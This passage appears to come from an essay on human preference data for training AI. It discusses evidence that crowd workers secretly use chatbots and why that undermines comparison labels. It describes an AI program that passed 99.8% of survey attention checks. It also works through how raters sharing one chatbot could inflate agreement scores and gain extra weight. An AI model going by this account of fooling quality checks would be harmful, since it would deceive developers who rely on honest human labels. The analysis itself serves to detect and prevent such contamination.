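The direct evidence that crowd workers use language models comes from writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46% of them used a language model. The study had only 44 workers, and language models do this task well. In a follow-up, the same group estimated the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about using language models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

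These percentages are not a reliable guide to chatbot use in comparisons. A person can choose between two short answers in a few seconds, which is quicker than asking a chatbot. The temptation to use one is much greater with two long technical answers, which are also the comparisons developers pay most for. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in comparisons, because the rater submits a click rather than text that can be examined.

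Ordinary attention checks are unlikely to catch AI-generated answers. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI program that fills in online surveys, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. A labelling vendor may know its staff, but an open crowd platform is about as vulnerable as an online survey.

Checks based on agreement could even make matters worse. Suppose five of 15 raters pass their questions to the same chatbot, so that any two of them agree 95% of the time, while every other pair of raters agrees 72.6% of the time. Average agreement rises to about 75%, so the crowd looks slightly better than an honest one. The eigenvector method assumes that raters make errors independently. These five don't, so it would give each of them about 1.3 times the weight of an honest rater.

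Machine answers also remove much of the reason for paying people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while AI comparisons have little noise and more bias. Collecting more data averages out the noise but not the bias. A developer who wants AI labels can buy them openly at a hundredth of the price and choose the model and the instructions. A developer who needs human raters should probably pay them by the hour, as Stiennon and colleagues did, because they then gain less by rushing. Occasionally asking raters to explain a choice in conversation also helps, which is practical with a team of 40 but not with an anonymous crowd of thousands.
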